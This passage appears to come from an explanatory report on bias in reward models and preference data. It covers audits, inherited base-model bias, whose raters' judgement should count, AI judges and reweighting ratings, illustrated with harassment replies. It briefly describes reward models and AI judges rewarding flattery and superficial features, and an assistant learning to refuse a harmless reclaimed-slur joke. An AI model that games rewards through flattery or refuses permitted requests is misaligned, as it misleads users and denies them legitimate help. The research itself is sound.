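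General benchmark scores don't reliably show how biased a reward model is. Among the 24 models with published scores, the scores correlated strongly with how well the models recognised safe and moral answers (0.80), but hardly at all with the size of their gender bias on WinoGender (−0.09). Models with higher scores showed fewer racial stereotypes, but this link disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared only models built on the same family of language models. The family was a better predictor than the score, which suggests that some of the bias was present before the models were trained on preference labels.

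### Three possible sources

When a reward model fails a text-swap test, the bias could have come from the raters, from patterns in the answers they compared, or from the underlying language model. Developers usually suspect the raters first, and the raters may indeed have preferred the joke more often when the woman wore a headscarf.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied how five superficial features of answers can mislead a reward model: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to add more of it. Rewriting can also change other things, such as making the style smoother, so the language model then rewrote each new answer to remove the feature. The team compared the two rewritten versions and ignored the original.

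Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39 percent of pairs overall and on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon.

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork dataset, so the team examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one of the two answers used a list, that answer was labelled the better one 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, it was labelled the better one 54.4 percent of the time. The raters may have chosen those answers for other reasons, such as better content. But the labels don't include the reason for each choice, and a list is much easier for a reward model to detect than good content.

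The same thing could happen with harassment even if no rater tolerates it. Suppose the developer uses a strong language model to write the joking replies and a weaker one to write the objecting replies. Raters who care only about clear writing will mostly choose the jokes, and the reward model may learn to reward joking. A developer can guard against this by having the same language model write both kinds of reply and checking that they are about equally long and helpful.

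The Skywork labels can't be the whole explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges, which preferred the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about 50 percent of the time. The four reward models preferred it about as often as people did. Correlations in one dataset can suggest the source of a bias but can't prove it.

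The best evidence that bias can come from the pretrained model is in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma models favoured words about relationships. Earlier work by some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest.

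The original language models already differed in the same way before anyone trained them on preferences, so the raters of the reward models' training data could not have caused this difference. Llama assigned relatively higher probabilities to the achievement words, and Gemma to the relationship words.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank answers written by their own base model, or a close relative, higher than other reward models do, even when they are trained on the same source of preference data. Reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, a family of open models, also ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork data did. An auditor who has a language model write the test answers should therefore use more than one, or the results may partly reflect how closely the reward model is related to the model that wrote the answers.

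### Changing the labels and the base model separately

A developer can separate these causes by training several reward models that differ only in their base model or only in their training labels. If the bias differs between them, whatever was changed affects it. Comparing finished reward models from different developers, as in the agreement audit on PRISM, gives much weaker evidence because the training settings usually differ too.

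Two teams have run both comparisons, with apparently opposite results.

| | Bias measured | Same labels, different base models | Same base model, different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Preference for answers with a stated race or gender | The models began with different preferences and ended with similar ones | The direction changed between Reddit comments and HH-RLHF |
| Christian and colleagues | Preference for words about achievement or relationships | The gap narrowed during training but often remained | The source of the labels made little difference, but more of them narrowed the gap |

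Kumar and colleagues trained seven base models into reward models on the same Reddit data. Before training, Flan-T5-Large strongly favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B favoured the reverse. After training, all the reward models favoured "woman" over the other gender statements and "black" over the other racial ones. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the dataset.

That conclusion seems right for this test, but it doesn't show that Reddit users favour women or Black people, because a dataset contains both answers and votes. On Reddit, the reward models gave higher scores with any identity statement than with none, including "I am a man." and "I am white." They may have learned that comments from personal experience get more upvotes. The team could check this by counting how often such statements appear in the winning and losing comments.

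Christian and colleagues trained reward models on a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, with identical settings. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With a second dataset, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A pair of reward models from other researchers had a large gap even after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method is designed to preserve more of the base model.

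Both results can be true. Reddit comments probably contain a strong signal about personal statements, which could overwhelm the base models' preferences. Ordinary preference data may contain much less about whether freedom is better than love, so more of the original tendency survives. If so, the base model could matter a lot for harassment, because a dataset of 77,000 pairs where 2 percent concern harassment has only 1,540 pairs to correct it. This is a guess, because Christian and colleagues measured values, not prejudice against groups, and a preference for "Love" is weak evidence of how a model treats a woman in a headscarf.

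A developer could test it directly. Two groups of raters would judge the same pairs about harassment, and the developer would train two base models on each group's labels. The text-swap test then measures how much more often the joking reply wins when the woman wears a headscarf. With invented results, the table might look like this:

| | Labels from group 1 | Labels from group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | 14 points | 6 points |
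| Base model 2 | 10 points | 2 points |

Changing the labels shifts the bias by 8 points with either base model, and changing the base model shifts it by 4 points with either set of labels. Ali and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the label half of this design, training models on one group's ratings at a time, but they measured toxicity rather than whether the models treated people differently.

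The developer should repeat each cell with several random seeds. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that strong reward models with partly overlapping training data leaned in different directions on WinoGender, and they suspect that much of this variation is specific to each training run. Comparing how often the joke wins is also safer than comparing raw rewards, because each reward model has its own scale.

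If all four cells had a similar bias, the cause could be a prejudice that both groups of raters share, or a pattern in the answers. The developer can distinguish these by running the text-swap test on the raters. Half of them, chosen at random, see the prompt with the headscarf, and the other half see it without. If the two halves' choices differ as much as the reward model's do, the model has probably learned the raters' prejudice. If both halves choose the joke equally often, the bias came from somewhere else, and replacing the raters won't remove it.

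### Repairing the bias with altered copies

A developer can sometimes reduce a bias without knowing its source. Kumar and colleagues made three extra copies of every preference pair, put randomly chosen identity statements in front of the answers, and kept the original label. The reward model learned that the statements don't predict which answer wins. After this training, adding identity statements changed its accuracy much less, and its ordinary accuracy barely fell. Training on statements about race also somewhat reduced the effect of statements about gender, and vice versa.

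Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote losing answers to contain more of a superficial feature and kept them labelled as losers. Training on these answers reduced the reward model's disagreement with the human majority from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average, but disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. It rose for lists because people do like them and the reward model had already matched that preference fairly well. A developer should therefore measure what people prefer before penalizing a feature.

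Copying labels is riskier for harassment than for legal advice. If the original label favors the joke, every copy trains the reward model to score the joke higher, whether or not the woman wears a headscarf. The shift would fall to zero because the model would favor the joke equally no matter who is harassed. Before copying the labels on harassing pairs, the developer needs to check which reply each one favors and correct any that are wrong.

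## Deciding whose judgement should count

A developer can correct a wrong label only after deciding which label is right. When 75 percent of group M prefer the joking reply and 80 percent of group W prefer the objecting one, an audit can measure the gap, but someone still has to choose whose preference the label should record. Developers who use majority vote make that choice by default. Fleisig (2026) argues in *Responsible Language Model Design for Complex Populations* that developers should make it openly, so that others can contest it. She describes a range from "democratic" labelling, in which everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven" labelling, in which only well-informed people vote. Medical questions belong near the expert end and a community's own rules near the democratic end, while harassment could plausibly go at either.

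### Five ways to settle the same pair

Suppose that group M makes up 80 percent of users and that the colleague's remark targets a member of group W.

| Whose judgement counts | Share preferring the joke | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All users in proportion | 64% | Joke |
| Both groups equally | 47.5% | Objection, narrowly |
| The group that the remark targets | 20% | Objection |
| People with relevant experience or training | Depends on who qualifies | Depends on who qualifies |
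| A written rule | No vote | Depends on the rule |

Counting each group in proportion to its share of users treats all users as equals, and the developer doesn't have to rank anyone. But users have different stakes in the assistant's response. Most members of M lose little if the assistant objects to the remark, while a member of W may get a joke from the assistant just after someone has harassed her.

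Counting groups equally stops M from outvoting W just because it is larger, but each member of W then counts four times as much as each member of M, which members of M may reasonably resent. The result also depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the developer splits M into younger and older people who vote alike, the average rises to 57 percent and the joke wins again.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) gives two reasons for deferring to the people a text targets: they would suffer the harm, and they probably know most about it. The approach works less well for a text that sets two groups against each other. It also means asking the people who receive the most abuse to read more of it, and in some countries members of a persecuted group can't safely identify themselves to a developer.

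Experience and training are often better guides to whose judgement should count than group membership. Fleisig cites a study of gang-related tweets in which people who knew the community's language made better-informed judgements than other raters. But the developer decides who counts as an expert, and can choose experts who already agree with the company.

A written rule can protect a small group regardless of how raters vote, and it doesn't require anyone's personal details. People still have to apply the rule, and the wording of the question can affect their answers. In an experiment that Fleisig describes, people were less likely to say that a rule had been broken than to say that the features it prohibited were present. Raters might therefore agree that a remark was about a colleague's body but hesitate to say that it broke the harassment policy.

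Sometimes the developer can avoid choosing between the groups. If M likes the joke because it is warm, and W likes the objection because it takes the remark seriously, a warm reply that takes the remark seriously may do better than either. That reply is worth writing and testing before the developer decides which group's preference to favour.

### What the raters are for

Coyne argues that whose judgement should count depends on why the developer consults raters. He distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

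In the extension role, raters stand in for the developer, who has no time to judge every answer. InstructGPT is his main example, because its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Whether a majority that tolerates harassment is right then depends on whether the developer agrees with it. A developer who objects to the joke can overrule the 64 percent, and one who finds it harmless can treat W's dissent as noise. This at least makes it clear who is responsible, but it protects W only if the developer shares W's objection.

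In the evidence role, raters help the developer find something out. The question may be factual, such as whether the joke would leave the woman worse off, and then votes matter only as far as the voters know the answer. By Condorcet's jury theorem, adding independent raters makes the majority more reliable if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. If the objection is the better reply, only 36 percent of the raters are right, so adding raters makes the majority label less reliable. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. He concludes that a wide range of raters matters more for questions like this than a proportional sample.

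Raters' judgements can also be evidence of what a community thinks. If the developer wants to know whether most people would find the joke offensive, the majority's tolerance is what the developer is trying to measure, so it isn't a mistake. The developer needs a representative sample and should record the 64–36 split.

In the authority role, raters are entitled to decide. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a random and representative panel whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow. A tolerant majority's decision carries the most weight in this role, because the developer can't set it aside merely for disagreeing with it. But the panel's view of what harm is must still be reasonable. The case for holding the losers to a majority decision is also strongest when they could win on other questions, and W may lose on every pair about harassment.

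Whose judgement counts therefore depends largely on how the developer describes the problem. Coyne recommends treating offensiveness as a matter of community standards, which would let the tolerant majority decide. If the developer asks about harm instead, the targets' knowledge counts for more. Harassment involves both offensiveness and harm, so its label could depend on a single word in the instructions.

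His solution is to split the judgement into separate questions and collect ratings differently for each. For the colleague's remark, that might look like this:

| Question | Role of the raters | Whom to ask | What a tolerant majority means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the remark fit the legal definition of harassment? | Evidence about a fact | People trained to apply the definition | Possibly a mistake |
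| Would this reply leave the woman worse off? | Evidence about a fact | People from varied backgrounds who have been harassed | Weak evidence, if the majority lacks the experience |
| Would most people find this reply offensive? | Evidence about community standards | A representative sample | The answer to the question |
| Should the assistant take sides in disputes at work? | Authority | A representative panel that the developer has agreed to obey | A decision, within reasonable limits |
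| Should the assistant sound formal or relaxed? | Extension | Raters who know the developer's style | Nothing, unless the developer agrees |

The developer still has to combine the answers. Coyne accepts this, and points out that how to weight them is itself a question that the developer or a panel could decide, or that could be settled with evidence.

He also warns against mixing conflicting roles. For example, a developer might hire raters because they agree with its own staff, then present their ratings as the public's judgement, keeping control while seeming to hand over responsibility.

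### Letting the developer choose a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool that requires the developer to state whose judgement counts. The developer fills a jury's 12 seats by choosing attributes such as gender, race and politics. A model trained on individual ratings predicts how each person in the dataset would rate a new comment. The tool then draws 100 juries that fit the description and reports a typical verdict.

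In the running example, a 12-member jury with two seats for W, close to W's share of users, would cast an expected 7.9 votes for the joke. The objection wins only when W has at least six seats. The tool can search for such thresholds automatically. A developer who wants the objection to win would have to state publicly that a fifth of users hold half the seats, and defend that allocation.

The team trained the jury learning model on Kumar's toxicity survey. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that uses no information about the rater. The standard classifier's error was much higher for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83). Jury learning nearly closed that gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62 respectively. When the model had only the raters' groups and not their identities, its average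 error was 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using individual identities.

Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries, 16 of which the team could analyse. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members among the dataset's raters. On average, they reversed 13.6 percent of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on the more divisive comments. Some of those reversals may have happened because the jury model predicts ratings better, not because the juries were more diverse. A jury matching the dataset's raters would have been a useful control.

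Jury learning doesn't ensure that developers choose jurors well. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own policy. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders try other juries.

They also suggest changing the jury's makeup to suit the topic. In their sample code, women get six of the jury seats when a post contains "#metoo". The colleague's remark contains no such keyword, so a system like this needs a better way to recognise who a text is about.

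### Predicting how the targets would rate a text

Fleisig and colleagues automated that step. One language model identifies the groups a text might harm. A second predicts how a particular person would rate the text from 0 to 4, based on that person's demographics and answers to questions such as whether toxic posts are a problem. The system combines the two to estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the text, so developers can find cases where that group would probably disagree with the majority.

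The second model was also trained on Kumar's survey. When it predicted the average rating from members of the group a comment targeted, its error was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that saw only the text. For all raters, the errors were 0.41 and 0.49. The system is less accurate for the people it is meant to represent than for raters overall, partly because few of them rated any one comment. In a check of 100 comments, it identified the targeted groups exactly 58 percent of the time and at least partly in 81 percent of cases.

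It is unclear how much the model learned about groups. Fewer than 9 percent of the distinct profiles belonged to more than one rater, so a full profile usually identifies one person. Most people in the test data had probably also rated comments in the training data, because the team split the dataset by comment. The model may therefore have partly recognised individuals. That would fit a later finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that demographic details barely improved predictions for people absent from the training data.

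Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to decide which texts need more ratings from a community, not to replace those ratings. That seems right. If the system predicts that women would call the joking reply harmful, the developer should ask women to rate it.

Later researchers have tried a cheaper method, telling a general-purpose language model to answer as a member of the group, with poor results. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had found a chatbot's reply less safe, and its answers had almost no correlation with the correct ones. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which tested a small Gemma model on ratings of AI-generated images, reports that describing the group to the model gave only a small and inconsistent improvement.

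Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, ran a larger test with 23 open models. They compared the spread of each model's ratings with the spread among real raters from each group, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The chat-ready models' offensiveness ratings matched those of Black raters less well when the models were told to answer as a Black person than when they were given no identity. The score fell by 0.074, and by 0.087 for Black women. The models seemed to be applying a stereotype of who takes offence. Women's real ratings were almost the same as the overall average, but telling the models to answer as a woman made them noticeably stricter.

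The offensiveness ratings came from POPQUORN, where Maurer and colleagues found no significant group differences after accounting for variation between individual raters. The figures for Black raters may therefore depend on a few people. The result for women is more convincing because both analyses suggest there was little difference to imitate.

### Replacing raters with written principles

A developer can also label most pairs without human raters. In constitutional AI, people write a set of principles, and a language model uses them to judge which of two replies is better. The model's choices become the preference labels. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) introduced a document that the company uses to train its general-access Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

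In Coyne's terms, whoever writes the principles takes the developer's role, and the AI judge supplies evidence from its training data about what the words mean. In a variant called collective constitutional AI, a representative group of outsiders chooses the principles, which gives the public some authority over them. But a principle such as "don't make light of harassment" determines the label only if the judge classifies the colleague's remark as harassment. Explanations leave more to the judge's interpretation than detailed rules would.

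AI judges don't interpret such words neutrally. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared language models with people on legal questions about what is reasonable. Overall, the models answered more like older, White, male and more educated people, although clear differences on individual questions were fairly rare. Occhipinti and colleagues likewise found that models given no demographic description matched White and college-educated raters best. The chat-ready models matched White raters more closely than Black raters by an average of 0.047, equivalent to moving about 19 percent of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale. There was almost no gap between men and women.

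For chatbot replies, the evidence about groups is less clear. Movva and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the safety of 350 conversations from DICES and compared its ratings with those of 112 people. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the average human rating, compared with 0.51 for the typical rater and 0.72 for the average of three random raters. GPT-4 did not agree significantly more or less with any of ten race-and-gender groups, but this is weak evidence of fairness because the groups were small. For Latina women, any correlation between 0.44 and 0.64 would have counted as no significant difference.

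GPT-4 was also stricter than the majority about prejudice. Of the 21 conversations that it called unsafe but most raters considered safe, 15 were ones in which the chatbot had made a biased statement or responded neutrally to a hateful one. An AI judge might therefore reject the joking reply where most raters would accept it. Someone who worries about tolerance of harassment may welcome this strictness, but it comes from the model's training and its prompt, and the developer controls at least the prompt.

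Written principles therefore make part of the decision public, which is an advantage over an unexplained majority vote, but most of the problem remains because the result still depends on which judge applies them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed fairly well about violence and extremism but often poorly about what it calls operational misuse. On whether a response included suitable warnings, one judge's agreement with the others in that category was only 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

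Judging replies to abuse may be especially hard. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared human ratings of replies to hate speech with those of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. Human and model ratings of a reply's suitability had an agreement of 0.03. Agreement varied with the group under attack, but it wasn't consistently lowest for any one group. A stronger judge might do much better, but a developer should check that it does before letting it choose between a joke and an objection as a reply.

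The usual way of checking an AI judge against human raters can miss group bias. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of three human ratings on each item with the AI's and measures whether agreement falls. The judge passes if it is clear that disagreement rises by no more than 10 percent. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. A judge could therefore pass because it shares the majority's views.

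On real data, the result depended heavily on the task. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.72 to 0.73 on ConvAbuse, a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots. On DICES, where raters judge the chatbot's reply, it lowered agreement from 0.20 to 0.14, and nine of the ten other AI judges lowered it too. Recognising abuse seems much easier than agreeing on how a chatbot should answer it.

Omar and colleagues recommend running the test separately within a smaller group to find out whether a judge reflects that group. About 100 items are often enough, but each needs at least three ratings from the group's members. A developer who replaces human raters with a judge to save money will still need some human raters to check the judge.

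### When the outnumbered group is more tolerant

Sometimes the majority is stricter than the smaller group, unlike in the examples so far, so deferring to the smaller group is not always the safe choice. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study in which less experienced raters were more likely than experienced ones to label posts as hate speech. In another, raters were less likely to find a text offensive if they learned that it was in African American English.

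Suppose a gay user wants help with a joke for his friends that uses a slur many gay people have reclaimed. Ten percent of the raters are gay, and 30 percent of them call the joke harmful, compared with 70 percent of the other raters. Overall, 66 percent of raters call it harmful, so the assistant learns to refuse, and the label works against the people it was supposed to protect. The arguments for deferring to the people the slur targets are as good here as before, since they understand the word better and would suffer most from a wrong label.

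Deferring to the people a joke targets is still safer than giving every group of raters equal weight, because equal weighting would also give extra influence to any small group that enjoys sexist jokes.

The hardest case is when the targets themselves tolerate real harassment. In an industry where remarks about women's bodies are common, 70 percent of the women might prefer the joking reply. They may have stopped noticing the harm, as Kumar's witnesses perhaps had. They may also know something outsiders don't, such as that women who complain there tend to lose their jobs. The first explanation makes their ratings weaker evidence about harm, while the second makes them better evidence about what advice is safe to follow. The votes look the same in both cases, so the developer has to ask for reasons.

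Even an informed majority of these women doesn't obviously have the right to decide for the other 30 percent. Each woman can laugh off a remark about herself, but a training label affects how the assistant answers all of them. When the women disagree this much, it may be better to train the assistant to ask the user what she wants to do than to pick one of the two replies for her.

A developer should commit to a rule before seeing which group is stricter. A developer who defers to the targets when they object, and overrules them when they don't, is following the developer's own view in every case. That can be defensible. For instance, a developer might treat a reply as harmful if either the targets or the majority say so, reasoning that mocking a harassed woman is worse than refusing to help with a joke. But this is the extension role, and the developer should take responsibility for it,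 including for refusing to help the gay user with a joke.

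## Reweighting ratings towards a target population

A developer who has decided whose judgement should count may find that the existing ratings come from the wrong mix of people. Reweighting corrects the mix without collecting new ratings, by counting some raters' judgements more than others'.

### From target shares to the loss

The developer first sets the share of the total weight each group should have. These shares have to match the population the ratings are meant to represent, because matching a more convenient one can increase the bias. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weights its survey of AI users to match the population of AI users instead of all adults. AI use rises with education and falls with age, so matching all adults would have made the sample look more like people who don't use AI.

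Each rating from group g then gets the weight

w(g) = target share of g / share of g in the data

Suppose 1,000 ratings of pairs like the one about the colleague's remark come 80 percent from group M and 20 percent from group W, and the developer wants the groups to count equally. Ratings from M get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625, and ratings from W get 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5. As before, 75 percent of M and 20 percent of W prefer the joking reply A to the objecting reply B. The weighted preference for A is

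0.8 × 0.625 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.475

so it falls from 64 to 47.5 percent. The weights then go into the loss, for a reward model or for DPO:

weighted loss = sum of (w × loss) / sum of w

Reweighting moves the best-fitting reward gap from 0.58 to −0.10, which slightly favours B. If the assistant starts out neutral, ideal training at β = 0.1 would then make it choose B 73 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent without the weights.

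Some raters judge far more pairs than others, so without a correction, someone who judged 100 pairs would have ten times the influence of someone who judged 10. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, avoid this by averaging each rater's loss over that rater's pairs before applying the weight. With this method, the shares in the weight formula should be shares of people rather than of ratings.

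If the training software doesn't accept weights, the developer can copy ratings instead. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, multiply all the weights by a constant and round each result to get the number of copies of that rating. Multiplying 0.625 and 2.5 by 1.6 gives 1 and 4, so each rating from W would appear four times.

### Weight first, merge later

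The developer needs to apply the weights before forming majority labels, because a merged label can't be assigned to any one group. Even weighting the votes within each panel isn't enough.

With three random raters per pair, a single member of W outweighs two members of M, by 2.5 to 1.25, and decides the label alone. But about half of the panels have no member of W, and those panels choose A 84 percent of the time. Overall, 54 percent of the labels favour A, although the weighted preference for A is only 47.5 percent. It is safer to put every rating into the loss separately, or to calculate the split within each group and combine the splits using the target shares.

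### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make the data less informative. The standard estimate of the loss is a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / sum of w²

In the example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 1,562.5, so the 1,000 weighted ratings give about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones. The 47.5 percent estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so we can't be confident that B is ahead.

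The true loss can be much larger than Kish's formula gives, because the formula accounts only for unequal weights. Suppose W's 200 ratings came from ten people who judged 20 pairs each. If each person's judgements are as strongly correlated as they seemed to be in POPQUORN, the 200 ratings are equivalent to only about 36 independent ones, yet they carry half the weight. This alone gives the weighted preference a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Each person also has 5 percent of the total weight, so one person with unusual taste could change which reply wins.

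A large weight amplifies a rater's careless ratings as well as the sincere ones. Ghafouri and colleagues report that about 27 percent of the PRISM participants they checked had scored at least one pair of similar prompts inconsistently. Developers should therefore be especially careful to check the raters who will get large weights, preferably by giving them repeated items.

### When several attributes matter

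Weighting on one attribute is easy, but developers often want to match the target population on gender, age, religion and experience of harassment together. The direct method gives every combination of categories its own weight. Seven attributes with four categories each make 16,384 combinations, but Sana and colleagues' dataset has only 1,394 PRISM raters. Most combinations would have no raters, and weighting can't replace missing ratings. Many others would have one rater, whose ratings would represent everyone in that group.

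Raking avoids this by matching the total for each attribute separately. Suppose 100 raters include 30 women and 15 people who have been harassed, and the targets are 50 and 30 percent. The developer first weights women up and men down until women make up 50 percent. This also raises the share of harassed raters, but only to 20 percent. Adjusting that share to 30 percent raises the share of women to 54 percent, so the developer adjusts for gender again and repeats both steps until both shares match their targets.

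| Raters | Number | Weight after raking |
|---|---|---|
| Women who have been harassed | 10 | 2.4 |
| Women who have not | 20 | 1.3 |
| Men who have been harassed | 5 | 1.2 |
| Men who have not | 65 | 0.67 |

Raking needs only the totals, which are much easier to find than the size of every combination. But the sizes of the combinations can still be wrong after raking. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, tried it on a million AI-generated profiles of fictitious Koreans. Before raking, the share of a subgroup defined by sex, age and province could be wrong by up to 1.81 percentage points. Raking reduced the largest error to 0.73 points. Against a different official count of the population, the largest error was 0.56 points before raking, so a developer should record the source and date of the target statistics.

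Another remedy is to cap the weights. Song and Hong note that the standards for Korean election polls allow weighting ratios between 0.7 and 1.5. If the developer applied the same limits to M and W, the effective sample size would rise from 640 to 878. But W would have only 35 percent of the weight, and the preference for A would be 56 percent, so the joke would win again. Capping would thus undo the decision to count the groups equally, so the developer should report each group's share of the weight after capping.

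Partial pooling is a more flexible way to handle small groups. It combines a group's own result with the overall result:

estimate for g = [n / (n + k)] × g's own average + [k / (n + k)] × overall average

Here n is the number of independent ratings from the group, and k is larger when ratings vary a lot within groups and little between them. With k = 10 and 200 ratings from W, the estimate of W's preference for A is 22 percent, close to the observed 20. With ten ratings, it is 42 percent, halfway between the observed 20 and the overall 64. Partial pooling prevents a few odd ratings from dominating, but it assumes that a group with little data resembles everyone else. With ten ratings, that assumption would make the joke win under equal weighting.

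Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, combined partial pooling with census weights in a study of 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who compared 28 language models. Each model has an overall skill score and adjustments for raters' age, ethnicity and politics. The team shrinks small adjustments towards zero, then averages them using census shares:

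population score = overall skill + α × (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average political adjustment)

The constant α, which is 1/√3, keeps the three adjustments combined from becoming too large. Age affected models' ranks the most. A model's rank within one age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity.

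This is a good example of the statistics, but the team used it to rank finished models, not to train them. The formula also adds the effects of age and ethnicity separately, so it would miss a view held mainly by, say, older Black raters. Raters rated 65 percent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety as ties, perhaps because ordinary conversations seldom test these qualities. Reweighting ratings of ordinary conversations may therefore do little to improve replies about harassment.

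*Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (2026) reports that partial pooling gives better estimates in small samples than filling small groups with AI-generated raters.

### Missing answers and missing people

Most datasets don't contain the information that weighting requires. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to examine 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. For 90 percent of the tasks, the papers described how the team recruited raters, but they gave the raters' language proficiency for only 24 percent and often omitted their demographics. Some teams may have collected these details without publishing them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn against pressing people for sensitive information that a task doesn't need.

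When only some raters leave a question blank, the developer must decide how to treat the blanks. Sana and colleagues put no quota on "prefer not to say", and Petrova and colleagues set the adjustment for an unrecorded attribute to zero. Both choices are reasonable if people who decline to answer are much like those who answer. Counting blanks as "no" is riskier. If half of W leave the question blank and the developer counts them as members of M, W ends up with 56 percent of the weight instead of 50.

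Weights also can't restore the views of people who never rated. Suppose W has 200 members, of whom 160 prefer the objection, and 100 of those 160 delete the app before anyone asks them. Among the remaining 100 members, 40 percent prefer the joke. Giving the groups equal weight would make the dataset look balanced, but it produces 57.5 percent for the joke because the members who stayed stand in for those who left.

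Weighting works only if the raters in each group resemble the people they represent, and if the groups differ in how they judge. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. Weighting harassment ratings by gender could easily have as little effect, since men and women in Kumar's survey judged toxic comments almost alike. Having been harassed made more difference, but census data don't cover it. To weight by it, a developer would need a good survey of the target population that includes the same question as the rater form.

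### What happens to the trained model

Researchers have published few experiments that reweight real preference data by group and then evaluate the trained model. Eckman and colleagues' experiment is only indirect evidence because it used simulated ratings and a text classifier. They took 3,000 tweets and simulated two equally common types of people, a strict type and a lenient type, with the strict type more likely to call a tweet offensive. One training set had six ratings per tweet from the lenient type and three from the strict type. Another corrected this imbalance by duplicating the strict type's ratings.

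After training on the corrected set, the classifier's probabilities matched the population's judgements about as well as if the raters had been balanced, but its accuracy at yes-or-no labels hardly changed. A reward model could show the same pattern, so an auditor who checks only which answer scores higher might miss the benefit. The size of the gap between the two answers' rewards also matters, because training amplifies it.

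Copying did not clearly improve the results for hate speech, which was much rarer in the data than offensive language, although the results looked better on the tweets that divided people most. The simulation was also close to a best case, because the simulated raters differed only by type and the researchers knew each rater's type exactly.

Sana and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, using 57,750 preference pairs from PRISM. They set targets for American adults on seven attributes, including religion, gender and education, then designed a lottery over panels of 145 raters that met the targets to within about 10 percent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on three versions of the data: the 5,737 pairs from a single drawn panel, all the pairs with each rater weighted by their chance of being drawn, and all the pairs unweighted.

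GPT-5.2 compared the models' answers to 3,000 questions, using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write. The reweighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0 percent of the time (range 50.6 to 53.4). The model trained on the panel beat the unweighted one 61.8 percent of the time.

The gain from reweighting is probably real but very small. Part of it may come from giving each rater equal influence, which the reweighted version did before applying the weights and the unweighted version apparently did not do.

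The panel's larger advantage is harder to explain. Sana and colleagues prove that the reweighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw, so both versions target the same mix of people. Training went through the panel's pairs about 20 times and the full dataset twice, but the models ranked in the same order when the team shortened the panel's training. Location doesn't explain the advantage either. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's US study, yet the panel did better than a subset that PRISM's creators had designed to represent Americans. Luck may have played a part, since the main experiment used a single panel. Training on several balanced panels and several random ones of the same size would show how much luck mattered.

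The experiment also doesn't show whether the groups that gained weight liked the new model better. That would require measuring each group's preferences before and after reweighting, on both ordinary pairs and pairs about harassment.

### Proportional answers without group labels
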